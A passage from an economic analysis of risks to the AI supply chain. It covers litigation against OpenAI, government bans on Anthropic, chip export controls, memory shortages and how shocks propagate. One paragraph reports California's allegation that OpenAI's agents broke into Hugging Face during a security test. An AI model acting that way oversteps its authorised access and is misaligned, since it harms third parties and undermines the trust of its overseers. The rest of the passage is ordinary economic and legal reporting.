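Musk's side had attributed up to $109.4 billion of the gains to OpenAI and up to $25.1 billion to Microsoft. Microsoft could have paid its part with about a fourth of one quarter's revenue. For OpenAI, paying the full amount in cash would have used up nearly all of the $122 billion it raised in March, leaving $12.6 billion, only a little more than its operating loss in the third quarter. But the judge could have let OpenAI pay its foundation in shares. At the March valuation of about $852 billion, $109.4 billion was 13 percent of the company. Paying in shares would have reduced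 the value of other shareholders' stakes but left OpenAI with the cash to pay for its computers.

Removing Altman and Brockman would not have cancelled any contracts, because OpenAI itself had signed them, though new managers might have reviewed a few. Law360 reports evidence that Altman owned stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies such as Helion Energy and Cerebras, which have made multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI. The board had removed Altman once before, in November 2023, and reinstated him within five days under pressure from Microsoft and OpenAI's employees.

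Reversing the restructuring would have been much more disruptive, because several later agreements depend on it. The 2025 settlement included OpenAI's $250 billion cloud contract with Microsoft, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. OpenAI signed its $38 billion contract with Amazon within a week. If the court had cancelled the whole settlement, Microsoft might have lost the purchase commitment and regained its right of first refusal over work that OpenAI had since promised to other cloud providers.

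The judge would also have had to decide what the investors in the March round now owned, since they had paid for ordinary shares without a cap on profits. Investors care enough about this that SoftBank's March 2025 funding agreement allowed a $40 billion round to shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

Microsoft would therefore have had to renegotiate its stake, its access to OpenAI's technology and the $250 billion contract, probably with both attorneys general involved. It would have had little reason to switch off OpenAI's computers in the meantime, because OpenAI was paying for them and a stoppage would have reduced the value of Microsoft's own shares.

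Oracle would have been in a weaker position. As far as the public knows, its $300 billion contract with OpenAI did not depend on the restructuring, but OpenAI needed new capital to make the later payments. Oracle's safest course would have been to finish the data centres that were nearly ready, delay the others and look for new tenants. Nvidia and its suppliers would then have lost orders, even though the court's ruling did not apply to them.

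Murray and Andhov argue that a victory for Musk could have "neutered" OpenAI and disrupted the AI sector. That is plausible if the court had reversed the restructuring, but much less so if it had ordered a payment in shares. A ruling against OpenAI would put more at risk now than in May, because Nvidia agreed in August to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's payments in Ohio.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

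Anthropic came closer to losing its suppliers than OpenAI did. It had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, under terms that prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, effective immediately. The wording appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

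Anthropic's three main cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are all military contractors. Along with Oracle, they share a military cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. SpaceX, a later supplier, launches military satellites. Taken literally, Hegseth's order would have made each of Anthropic's suppliers choose between the armed forces and Anthropic. Having several providers would not have protected Anthropic, because the order applied to all of them.

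Amazon might have chosen Anthropic if it had considered only contract values, because Anthropic now owes it an average of $11 billion a year, more than the military cloud contract's total value over several years. But Amazon also sells to many other parts of the government, and the court noted that the department could have enforced the order quietly by giving future contracts to someone else.

Cloud providers never had to decide whether to comply, because the court suspended the order on 26 March, 27 days after Hegseth announced it. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with the company.

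Another court left a narrower ban in place. The department had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a rarely used procurement law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, according to Notice & Comment. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause the designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during an active conflict, according to MeriTalk. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for its view that Claude posed a security risk (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)).

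The two rulings can both stand because they concern separate designations under separate laws. The surviving designation restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It doesn't stop Amazon from renting computers to Anthropic or a defence contractor from using Claude on civilian projects. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

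Companies may still avoid Anthropic more than the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions, before the March injunction, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the government's full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

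That forecast assumed that the broad ban would return, and it hasn't. Anthropic's revenue kept growing, and investors bought its shares in November while the designation was in force. Anthropic can therefore survive without military work. But during those 27 days, Hegseth's order, read literally, required Anthropic's cloud providers to cut it off, which would have stopped most of its business.

The appeals court's reasoning may affect other labs too. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, warns that the decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk and creates more uncertainty for contractors. The government also has a law for compelling supply, the Defense Production Act. Three days before the ban, Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions.

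### The order that stopped two models

The government next intervened against Anthropic's products. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, alongside the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both models, and they returned on 1 July (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*).

The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, and an online service can't easily check every user's nationality. Anthropic may therefore have found it simpler to withdraw the models for everyone.

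The withdrawal lasted 19 days and did little visible damage, since customers could go back to older Claude models. An order against every version of Claude would have cost Anthropic far more. Over 19 days, the company would lose about $3.5 billion of revenue at the third quarter's rate of sales, and it would owe about $3.7 billion for those days of computing under its contracts for the coming year. Its cash and credit could cover that, but a ban of a year or more would threaten its payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

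OpenAI soon faced a similar restriction. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. OpenAI said it didn't want this to become the normal process, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models before release. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created a licensing system in practice, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion. The two groups usually disagree about regulation, which makes their agreement more persuasive. The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but had not published it when Conner wrote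 in October.

The secrecy makes planning harder. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called the approval process "almost vibes-based" in comments reported by PYMNTS. A lab may order computing power for a new model a year or more ahead under take-or-pay contracts, so if the government delayed the model's release, the lab would be hurt first. Its cloud suppliers would lose money only if the delay lasted long enough for the lab to run out of cash.

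### Licences to sell chips

Governments have controlled exports of chips for longer than exports of models. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with performance low enough to comply with earlier US rules. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence for the H20 as well. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, about a tenth of that quarter's revenue, for unsold stock and orders it had placed with suppliers. It also couldn't ship $2.5 billion of H20 chips that quarter.

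The loss was large because Nvidia had made the H20 only for the Chinese market, and customers elsewhere could buy faster accelerators. The US government agreed to issue licences a few months later, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025.

The H200, a more powerful chip, met the same obstacle. Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the proceeds, and the Commerce Department set out the licence rules in January. China then restricted purchases. In late February, Nvidia reported that the United States had approved small amounts, but that the company had earned no revenue from them and didn't know whether China would allow the imports. Either government can therefore block the sales on its own.

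The loss of the Chinese market helps American labs in one way, because accelerators for China use TSMC wafers and HBM that could otherwise go into chips for American data centres. Nvidia's quarterly revenue has grown from $44 billion to $116 billion since the quarter of the H20 charge, so the loss cost it sales without endangering the company. Losing the same market during a glut would hurt much more.

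In December 2024 the United States also restricted exports of HBM to China. The rule covers HBM made in South Korea because the makers use American technology. Samsung had the most Chinese business to lose, but it has since found plenty of other buyers because of the shortage.

Permission to import equipment into China may matter more for the supply of memory. SK Hynix makes roughly a third of its ordinary DRAM at Wuxi, the site of its 2013 fire. In 2025 the United States withdrew the standing permission that let SK Hynix and Samsung bring American tools into their Chinese factories, then granted approvals for 2026 only. If the US government refused to renew them, the Wuxi factory could keep running for a time, but SK Hynix couldn't upgrade it and would find it harder to repair. As Wuxi's output fell, SK Hynix would have a reason to shift some of its Korean wafers from HBM to ordinary DRAM.

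Other governments control parts of the supply chain. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell an EUV machine to China. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia, China blocked exports from the company's packaging plant in China. Nexperia's chips are simple and cheap, but carmakers began to run short of them within weeks. A similar ban on power management chips could delay AI servers.

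### Tariffs, patents and California's lawsuit

A tariff raises the price of chips but doesn't stop their sale. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law Trump had used for many of his tariffs doesn't authorise tariffs. The ruling didn't cover tariffs under other laws. These included a 25 percent tariff that Trump had announced in January on certain advanced chips, on national security grounds, which exempted chips for American data centres.

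Even without the exemption, Nvidia could absorb much of the cost. Suppose it sells an accelerator for $100 that costs $25 to make. A 25 percent tariff on the full price would raise the buyer's cost to $125. If Nvidia cut its price to $80, the buyer would again pay $100, and Nvidia's gross margin would fall from 75 to 69 percent. A server assembler with a margin of only a few percent could not do this. A broad chip tariff could therefore move assembly to other countries, but it is unlikely to make a lab change its accelerator or cloud provider.

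Patent damages are also small compared with sales of AI memory. Texas juries have awarded Netlist, a small American memory company, $303 million and $118 million against Samsung and $445 million against Micron. The $303 million award was partly for HBM. The three awards total $866 million, a tenth of Bernstein's estimate of Samsung's HBM revenue for the third quarter of 2026. The memory makers have challenged both the awards and the patents.

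An import ban would be far more serious. In 2025, Netlist asked the US International Trade Commission to bar imports of Samsung memory that infringes its patents. The commission must consider the public interest before ordering a ban, and the president can overturn one within 60 days, as the Obama administration did in 2013 with a ban on some older iPhones. A memory shortage would give a president an obvious reason to do the same. Samsung could also end the dispute by paying for a licence.

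California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which is only weeks old, is harder to judge. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI*, the state sued in November 2026, alleging that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in July, and that inadequate safeguards had made the break-in foreseeable. OpenAI could probably afford a fine, but an order restricting how it tests or releases its models could delay the revenue it needs for its computing contracts.

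California also has more power over OpenAI's structure than Musk does. The attorney general supervises the state's charities and has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust. He accepted the 2025 restructuring, so he would need new grounds to challenge it. The November suit concerns safety, but it gives OpenAI and its investors another reason to stay on good terms with the state.

### How likely is a drastic remedy?

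Judges often avoid remedies that would harm outsiders, and a remedy is harder to get when it would harm more companies. In 2001 an appeals court overturned an order to split Microsoft in two, and in 2025 a judge who had found that Google illegally maintained a search monopoly refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. In the Anthropic case, the Northern District court described another example, in which the Ninth Circuit left an unlawful government decision in force because cancelling it would have been economically disastrous and might have caused blackouts. Microsoft and Oracle could make a similar argument against breaking up OpenAI.

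Musk also had to win at five stages. He needed to show that he had sued in time, that a charitable trust existed and that OpenAI's leaders had breached it. The judge then had to reverse the restructuring rather than order a payment, and the appeals court had to uphold that decision. If he had an even chance at each stage, the chance that the restructuring would be reversed was about 3 percent (0.5⁵). This is only an illustration, because the stages aren't independent and most legal analysts thought his case was weak.

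A 3 percent chance of losing a $300 billion contract is an expected loss of $9 billion in revenue, twice Nvidia's H20 charge. Oracle's actual expected loss is smaller, because it wouldn't have to pay for data centres it hadn't built and could rent others to new tenants. But the average doesn't show how much the outcomes vary. Nvidia lost a tenth of one quarter's revenue, while Oracle could lose contracted sales equal to more than four times its forecast revenue for fiscal 2026. Oracle can't treat a loss of that size as an ordinary business cost, even if it is very unlikely.

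Government orders can take effect without passing through these stages. Nvidia had to stop selling the H20 at once, and Anthropic lost Fable 5 three days after its release. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory licensing system for AI models without a basis in statute. The March injunction supports this view, since the court suspended Hegseth's broadest order within a month. But the Commerce Department already has statutory authority for export controls, and the Washington appeals court deferred to the military on the narrower designation.

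A lab may also decide not to sue. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in response to government pressure, so there was no formal ban for a judge to suspend. Labs and chipmakers need export licences, permits and government customers, so they have reason to comply with requests they might defeat in court. Executive orders and informal requests are therefore a more immediate danger to the supply of AI computing power than a court-ordered break-up.

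## How a failure spreads through the AI economy

If a memory plant or an AI lab failed, companies that have never bought an accelerator would also lose money. A phone maker competes with Nvidia for memory, and a pension fund may own bonds that paid for a data centre. The size of the damage depends partly on how badly users need the missing product, which its price may not reflect.

### Why a cheap input can cause a large loss

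In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a theorem about how a shock to one producer affects a whole economy. If markets work efficiently, a small shock changes total output in proportion to the producer's sales as a share of GDP. The same reasoning applies to one industry and its inputs. If an input makes up 1% of an industry's costs and 20% of it disappears, the industry's output should fall by 0.01 × 20% = 0.2%.

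The theorem works because companies keep buying an input until one more unit is worth only its price. If they lose a few units, the value they lose is roughly the price of those units. But they give up the least valuable uses first, so each further unit they lose is a bigger loss.

Walmart and American electricity producers each have sales of about 4 percent of US GDP, so Hulten's theorem gives them equal weight. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) uses this example to explain why sales are a poor measure of importance when a shock is large. Most Walmart shoppers could go to another shop, but a factory without electricity has to close.

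The loss of output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily users can replace one input with others. At an elasticity of 0.1, if memory's price doubled relative to other parts, designers would use only about 7 percent less memory with the same amount of everything else. At zero, the fixed-proportions rule applies and designers can't economise at all. The table gives the loss of output when a fifth of an input worth 1 percent of costs disappears. It uses a standard production formula and assumes that nobody can move workers or machines to make more of the missing input.

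| Elasticity of substitution | Loss of output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% |
| 0.02 | 12% |
| 0 | 20% |

The loss stays below 1 percent until substitution is almost impossible, then rises steeply. Accelerator makers are near the bottom of the table in the first months of an HBM shortage, because they can't redesign a product that fast. The economy as a whole is much nearer the top, since most businesses could manage with less AI computing.

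When users can't replace an input, they spend a larger share of their money on it as it becomes scarce. Baqaee and Farhi measured this effect for crude oil in the 1970s. Accounting for oil's rising share of spending raised their estimate of the damage from the oil shocks from 0.23 to 0.61 percent of world output. Buyers have also spent a larger share of their money on DRAM during the present shortage.

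Baqaee and Farhi also distinguish between companies and industries. Companies within an industry usually make similar products, so customers of a failed company can switch to another, but products from different industries can seldom replace each other. As long as memory makers have no spare capacity, however, a failed company's customers cannot switch, so its failure does the damage of an industry-wide shock.

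### What happened after earlier disruptions

Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, used natural disasters to measure how far disruption to a supplier spreads. They identified listed companies headquartered in US counties hit by major disasters over a 30-year period. They found those companies' customers through the disclosures of large customers that US accounting rules require, then compared changes in the customers' sales with changes at companies whose suppliers were not hit.

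After a disaster struck a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by an average of 2 to 3 percentage points. Their sales didn't later rise above the normal level to make up for the loss, and their share prices fell by about 1 percent. The customers' other suppliers lost business too. Each dollar of sales that a supplier lost led to $2.40 in lost sales for its customers.

The damage spread only from suppliers whose products were hard to replace. Barrot and Sauvagnat identified these suppliers by the type of goods they made, their research spending and their patents. HBM makers would qualify on all three measures.

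The study probably understates the effect in one way, because a company's factories may be far from its headquarters. It also compares affected customers with unaffected ones, so it can't measure an event that harms every customer at once, such as a long closure of TSMC. In a summary for VoxEU, Barrot and Sauvagnat suggest that strikes and changes of management could have effects similar to those of disasters.

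The March 2011 earthquake in Japan was a much larger test. In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021) found that the disruption spread from companies in the disaster area to their customers and suppliers elsewhere, including those with only indirect links. In an early version of the study, the effect on customers was still measurable three links away from companies that had gone out of business.

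Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the earthquake and its aftermath reduced Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points, although the four worst-hit prefectures produced less than 5 percent of the country's output. The finding about suppliers matters for AI because it suggests that damage can also spread from a customer to its suppliers.

The carmakers' shortage of 2021 is the best-known case involving chips. In the spring of 2020, carmakers expected a long slump and cancelled chip orders. Foundries gave the capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics, so when car sales recovered, carmakers had to wait for chips. Early in 2021, extreme cold in Texas and a fire at a Renesas plant in Japan stopped several factories that made chips for cars.

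That September, the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would cut carmakers' output by 7.7 million vehicles and their sales by $210 billion for the year. A car contained roughly $500 worth of chips, so the missing chips were worth at most about $4 billion. Used-car prices in the United States rose 37 percent in 2021. Carmakers put the chips they could get into their most profitable models, and several had record profits.

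Two differences make AI companies less vulnerable than carmakers were. AI companies can outbid most other buyers of memory and advanced chips, which pushes part of a shortage onto makers of phones and laptops. They can also keep earning money from accelerators they already have, whereas a carmaker can sell each car only once. However, a fast-growing AI lab needs new accelerators every month just to keep up with demand.

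### If a memory plant stopped

An accident at a large memory site could cut the world's supply of new accelerators by a quarter for six months. That is about the loss expected from a failure of SK Hynix or Samsung in 2027, according to the earlier estimates.

Memory prices would rise within days, long before anyone ran out, as they did after the 2013 fire at SK Hynix's Wuxi factory. Companies that buy on the open market would pay the higher price immediately, while fixed-price contracts would protect others for a time.

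The owner of the damaged site would probably declare force majeure, which excuses a company from delivering after an event outside its control. Its contract customers would have to look for memory elsewhere. Other memory makers would serve their own contract customers first. Phone makers, small server makers and AI clouds without contracts would have to bid for whatever remained.

Once stocks of HBM ran out, Nvidia would finish fewer accelerators and need fewer boards and power supplies. Barrot and Sauvagnat's results suggest that the makers of those parts would lose sales even though nothing was wrong at their factories. TSMC would lose less, because other customers are waiting for its wafers.

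Computing would then become more expensive. If the world's computing capacity normally doubles every nine months, it would be about 9 percent below plan at the end of the six months. Rents for accelerators would rise until users wanted 9 percent less computing. If users cut their computing by 5 percent for every 10 percent rise in rent, rents would rise by about a fifth.

Cloud companies with working machines would profit from this as old contracts expired. Labs with long contracts for machines already in service would keep them at the old rate, but labs that needed more machines would have to pay extra or limit what their users could do. Lenders would mostly be safe, because the accelerators that back their loans would gain value.

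The exceptions are cloud companies that have borrowed to build data centres and are still waiting for chips. They would owe interest on empty buildings, and some of their customers could cancel their contracts if the capacity arrived too late. A shortage could bankrupt such a company even while demand for computing was at a record high.

### If a large lab couldn't pay

If investors refused to finance a lab of OpenAI's size and it stopped paying most of its bills, the prices of its suppliers' shares and bonds would fall first, as investors guessed which of them had the largest contracts with the lab.

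Cloud companies would then offer the lab's machines to other customers. If rival labs didn't need them all, rents would fall, including at cloud companies that had never served the failed lab. Their customers would ask for lower prices at renewal or move to a cheaper provider.

With machines idle, cloud companies would postpone new data centres and order fewer accelerators. Nvidia would try to reduce its own orders, but it has already committed $390 billion to suppliers. Memory makers would switch wafers from HBM to ordinary DRAM, so the price of DRAM would fall and phone makers could afford more of it.

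Falling rents would also hurt lenders. Suppose an AI cloud bought $10 billion of accelerators with $2 billion of its own money and $8 billion of loans. If rents and the accelerators' value both fell 40 percent, the accelerators would be worth $6 billion. Lenders that had to seize and sell them would lose $2 billion.

Lenders would then become more careful with all borrowers. If they wanted an AI cloud to pay 40 percent of the price itself instead of 20 percent, the same $2 billion of its own money would buy $5 billion of accelerators instead of $10 billion, even if it had never done business with the failed lab. Where suppliers have guaranteed their customers' debts, part of the lenders' losses would pass to the suppliers just as their sales were falling.

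*Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026), a theoretical paper, combines slow price changes with defaults and finds that a shock to one industry can do more harm than Hulten's theorem predicts. In the model, the theorem holds again once prices have adjusted. AI companies may need longer than most to adjust, because their contracts fix prices and quantities for years.

Rival labs and AI users would benefit from cheaper computing. But memory makers and foundries would cancel new factories, so there could be another shortage if demand recovered.

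### What prices reveal

Nvidia would sell fewer accelerators whether supply became scarce or demand weakened, so a fall in its sales wouldn't be enough to identify the cause. Accelerator prices would help distinguish the two, since they rise when supply is scarce and fall when demand is weak.

| Sign | A memory plant stops | A large lab can't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for an accelerator | Rises | Falls |
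| Market price of DRAM | Rises within days | Falls as orders shrink |
| Waiting time for new accelerators | Longer | Shorter |
| Shares of the other memory makers | Probably rise | Fall |
| Interest rates for AI clouds | Little change, except for those waiting for chips | Rise |

Open-market prices give the earliest warning, because contract prices can stay unchanged for months. Prices and waiting times can both overstate a shortage if buyers panic and order more than they need. A war over Taiwan would make accelerators scarce and, at the same time, frighten lenders into cutting off credit.

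### Fewer phones and PCs

The memory shortage is already having some of the effects of a plant shutdown, although no plant has shut down. In February 2026, the research firm IDC (2026) forecast that smartphone shipments would fall 12.9 percent in 2026 and rise slightly in 2027. It raised the forecast decline for 2026 to 13.9 percent in May and 16.7 percent in August.

Smartphone shipments fell a record 22 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). The fall was smaller than the 27.2 percent IDC had forecast in August for the second half of the year. In December, IDC changed its forecast for the whole of 2026 to a fall of 14 percent.

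The outlook for 2027 has become much worse. IDC now expects phone shipments to fall another 12.6 percent that year, to 953 million, the first total below a billion since 2012 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). It also expects PC shipments to fall 13.9 percent in 2026 and 11.2 percent in 2027, to their lowest level since 2005. Phone shipments should recover by only 3.1 percent in 2028, according to a Chinese news report on the same forecast (快科技, 2026, *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部*).

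IDC forecasts a record 16.7 percent drop in smartphone shipments in 2026 and mainly blames AI data centres. Long-term supply agreements and AI orders that buyers can no longer cancel take up about half of the available capacity for DRAM and flash memory. By August, phone makers' memory costs had risen more than 300 percent in a year, according to *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026).

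Prices support IDC's explanation. IDC expects the average phone price to rise 28.7 percent in 2026 and another 16.5 percent in 2027, to $682. If people had lost interest in new phones, makers would have cut prices to sell them. Part of the increase comes from cheap models disappearing, which raises the average even if no other phone becomes more expensive. But the price of memory has also risen steeply.

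Higher memory prices affect cheap phones most because memory is a larger part of their cost. For example, if a $100 phone contains $15 of memory and the price of memory quadruples, the phone costs $45 more to make, or 45 percent of its old price. For a $1,000 phone with $60 of memory, the extra cost is $180, or 18 percent. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Apple's shipments should fall only 2.8 percent in 2027.

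The burden therefore falls mainly on people in poorer countries. In May, IDC forecast that phone shipments in 2026 would fall 23 percent in the Middle East and Africa, but only 6.3 percent in North America. Phone makers' total revenue doesn't reflect this burden. IDC expects it to grow 1.9 percent in 2027 even as millions of people go without a new phone.

### The share falls of 8 October 2026

Investors were briefly alarmed about demand in October. On October 8, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, below the $68 billion widely reported two months earlier. Shares fell across the AI supply chain, and Nvidia's market value dropped by more than $160 billion, over three times OpenAI's annualized revenue.

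| Company | Fall on 8 October | Main connection with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 8% | Rents computers to OpenAI |
| Oracle | 5.5% | Has a contract reportedly worth $300 billion |
| Intel | 5.3% | No large contract known |
| Micron | 4.8% | Supplies memory, mostly through other companies |
| Broadcom | 4.4% | Designs a chip with OpenAI |
| AMD | 3.9% | Sells accelerators to OpenAI, which can buy AMD shares almost for free |
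| TSMC | 3.0% | Makes most of the accelerators |
| Nvidia | 2.9% | Supplies OpenAI and owns shares in it |

*AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) and *OpenAI被曝年化收入不及预期，多只美股半导体股集体下挫* (郑, 2026) report these falls, and *Why Oracle (ORCL) Shares Are Trading Lower Today* (FinancialContent, 2026) reports Micron's.

According to Wheatley, the $68 billion figure counted sales through partners the way Anthropic does, while the $50 billion figure used OpenAI's own method. The $18 billion gap was therefore a difference in accounting rather than lost revenue, but it still moved the shares of companies whose contracts and customers hadn't changed.

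The news about OpenAI's revenue came on the same day as a jump in oil prices, which also pushed shares down, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Stocks Close Mostly Lower On Spike In Oil Prices* (2026). Some chip shares had also risen quickly in the days before, with Broadcom up almost 10 percent. The S&P 500, a broad index of American shares, fell 0.5 percent. Subtracting that from the falls in CoreWeave and Nvidia leaves about 7.5 and 2.4 percentage points, which gives a rough idea of how much was specific to AI.

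The pattern fits a fear of weak demand. CoreWeave and Oracle fell the most in the table, and both depend heavily on OpenAI and have borrowed to expand. Micron also fell, although it would normally gain from trouble at a rival's plant. But Intel, which has no comparable contract, fell almost as much as Oracle, so investors were also selling chip shares in general.

### Credit and GDP

The loss of AI investment would reduce American GDP less than the size of the boom might suggest, because most of the money buys imported equipment, which adds to GDP in Taiwan and South Korea instead. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent. Including the effect of rising share prices, which make people feel richer and spend more, brings his estimate to about 0.6 percent.

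On these figures, an accident that disrupted the supply of memory chips and cut AI investment by a quarter would reduce US GDP by less than 0.1 percent. The failure of an AI lab could do more damage because it could end both the AI build-out and the stock market boom. Losing the full 0.6 percent of GDP would cost the United States roughly $190 billion a year.

The loss could be larger than that if credit became scarce. Furman's estimate covers what the boom has added, but a crash can also destroy companies that were sound before it. Banks and funds that lost money on data centres might lend less to businesses unrelated to AI, as the Bank of England has warned. The damage would depend heavily on who held the debt. Microsoft's shareholders can lose a great deal without anyone going bankrupt, but a bank or an AI cloud company with large debts can fail after a much smaller loss.

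The countries that make the equipment would be hit harder. The Bank of Korea estimates $100 billion in lost exports, which is more than 5 percent of South Korea's GDP, although the effect on GDP would be smaller because part of the exports' value comes from imported materials. A war over Taiwan would cost the world trillions of dollars, but much of that loss would be unrelated to AI.

Losing access to AI itself would probably reduce output only a little now. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". The lost output could grow as companies reorganise their work around AI and dismiss the people who could do it without AI. In Baqaee and Farhi's terms, AI would then become less like Walmart and more like electricity, and its share of spending would be a worse guide to the damage from an outage.

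### How long AI would be delayed

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown at that rate since 2024. This makes it possible to convert a cut in supply into a delay. If a fraction c of new capacity is missing, then

delay = 9 × log₂(1/(1 − c)) months

For a cut of 25 percent, the delay is 9 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 3.7 months, which means the industry would be adding computing power at the rate it had reached 3.7 months earlier.

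The total computing power in use would fall behind by less, because machines already installed would keep running. The table assumes that this total also doubles every nine months, that the cut lasts six months, and that production then returns to its planned level.

| Cut in new capacity | Delay in new capacity | Total capacity below plan after six months | Delay in total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
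| 10% | 1.4 months | 4% | 0.5 months |
| 25% | 3.7 months | 9% | 1.3 months |
| 50% | 9.0 months | 19% | 2.7 months |
| 75% | 18.0 months | 28% | 4.2 months |

The last row roughly equals the loss from a half-year closure of Taiwan's chip factories. The delay shrinks over time. A year after the 25 percent cut ended, total capacity would be only 4 percent below plan, a delay of about two weeks, because the missing accelerators would be a small part of a much larger total. These figures assume that the damaged plant returns to its planned growth at once. If it returned only to its old level of output, the delay would last longer.

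AI progress would probably slow less than the growth of computing power, because researchers also improve models through better algorithms and training data, and labs can protect important research by giving it machines that now serve users. But experiments on algorithms also need accelerators, so the shortage would still slow research somewhat. The delay would vary by lab. A lab with contracts for finished machines might lose no time, while a smaller rival might have to delay training its next model until the shortage ended.

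If a large lab failed, the same formula would apply to the fall in new capacity, but the delay would have different causes. The failed lab's machines would still exist, and other labs could rent them cheaply, so research elsewhere might speed up for some months. The slowdown would come later, because fewer new data centres would have been built. It could also last much longer than the six months in the table, because lenders may take years to regain confidence, whereas engineers can repair a factory on a schedule.

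## Whether spreading purchases removes the dependence

A lab with contracts for finished machines can avoid delays from a shortage that holds up its rivals, so companies throughout the supply chain are seeking such contracts. They are also renting from more cloud providers and designing their own chips. Some of these measures remove a single point of failure, but others only shift the damage to another company or make the dependence harder to see.

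### Reserving supply

Nvidia has reserved more than anyone else. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. The July total came mainly from long-term memory contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"* (정, 2026). In October, *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reported further deals with six suppliers of circuit boards, packaging, chip testing and optical links. Kress said on Nvidia's November earnings call that some of the agreements run to the end of the decade (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

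These contracts give Nvidia higher priority with its suppliers, but they don't guarantee memory if a factory burns down. If SK Hynix declared force majeure, Nvidia could go without chips even though its contract was valid. Reserved capacity can also be in the same place as the production it supports. Kinsus, which makes the boards under large processors, plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia more than 3.5-fold by the third quarter of 2028. The new lines will be in Taoyuan, in northern Taiwan, so a blockade would cut off both them and TSMC.

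The contracts do help to end the shortage. Memory and board makers have been through several gluts and hesitate to build factories without a committed buyer. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in November 2025 that suppliers could "take it to the bank", meaning they could rely on Nvidia's balance sheet (PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Rejects 'AI Bubble' After Record Q3 Results*). Nvidia takes on part of the risk that the new factories won't be needed. But until those factories open, almost every extra wafer for Nvidia comes out of another buyer's supply.

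Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that Nvidia's purchases deny its rivals enough capacity at TSMC and other contractors. Google, Amazon and AMD still get wafers and packaging there, but not enough to grow as fast as they would like.

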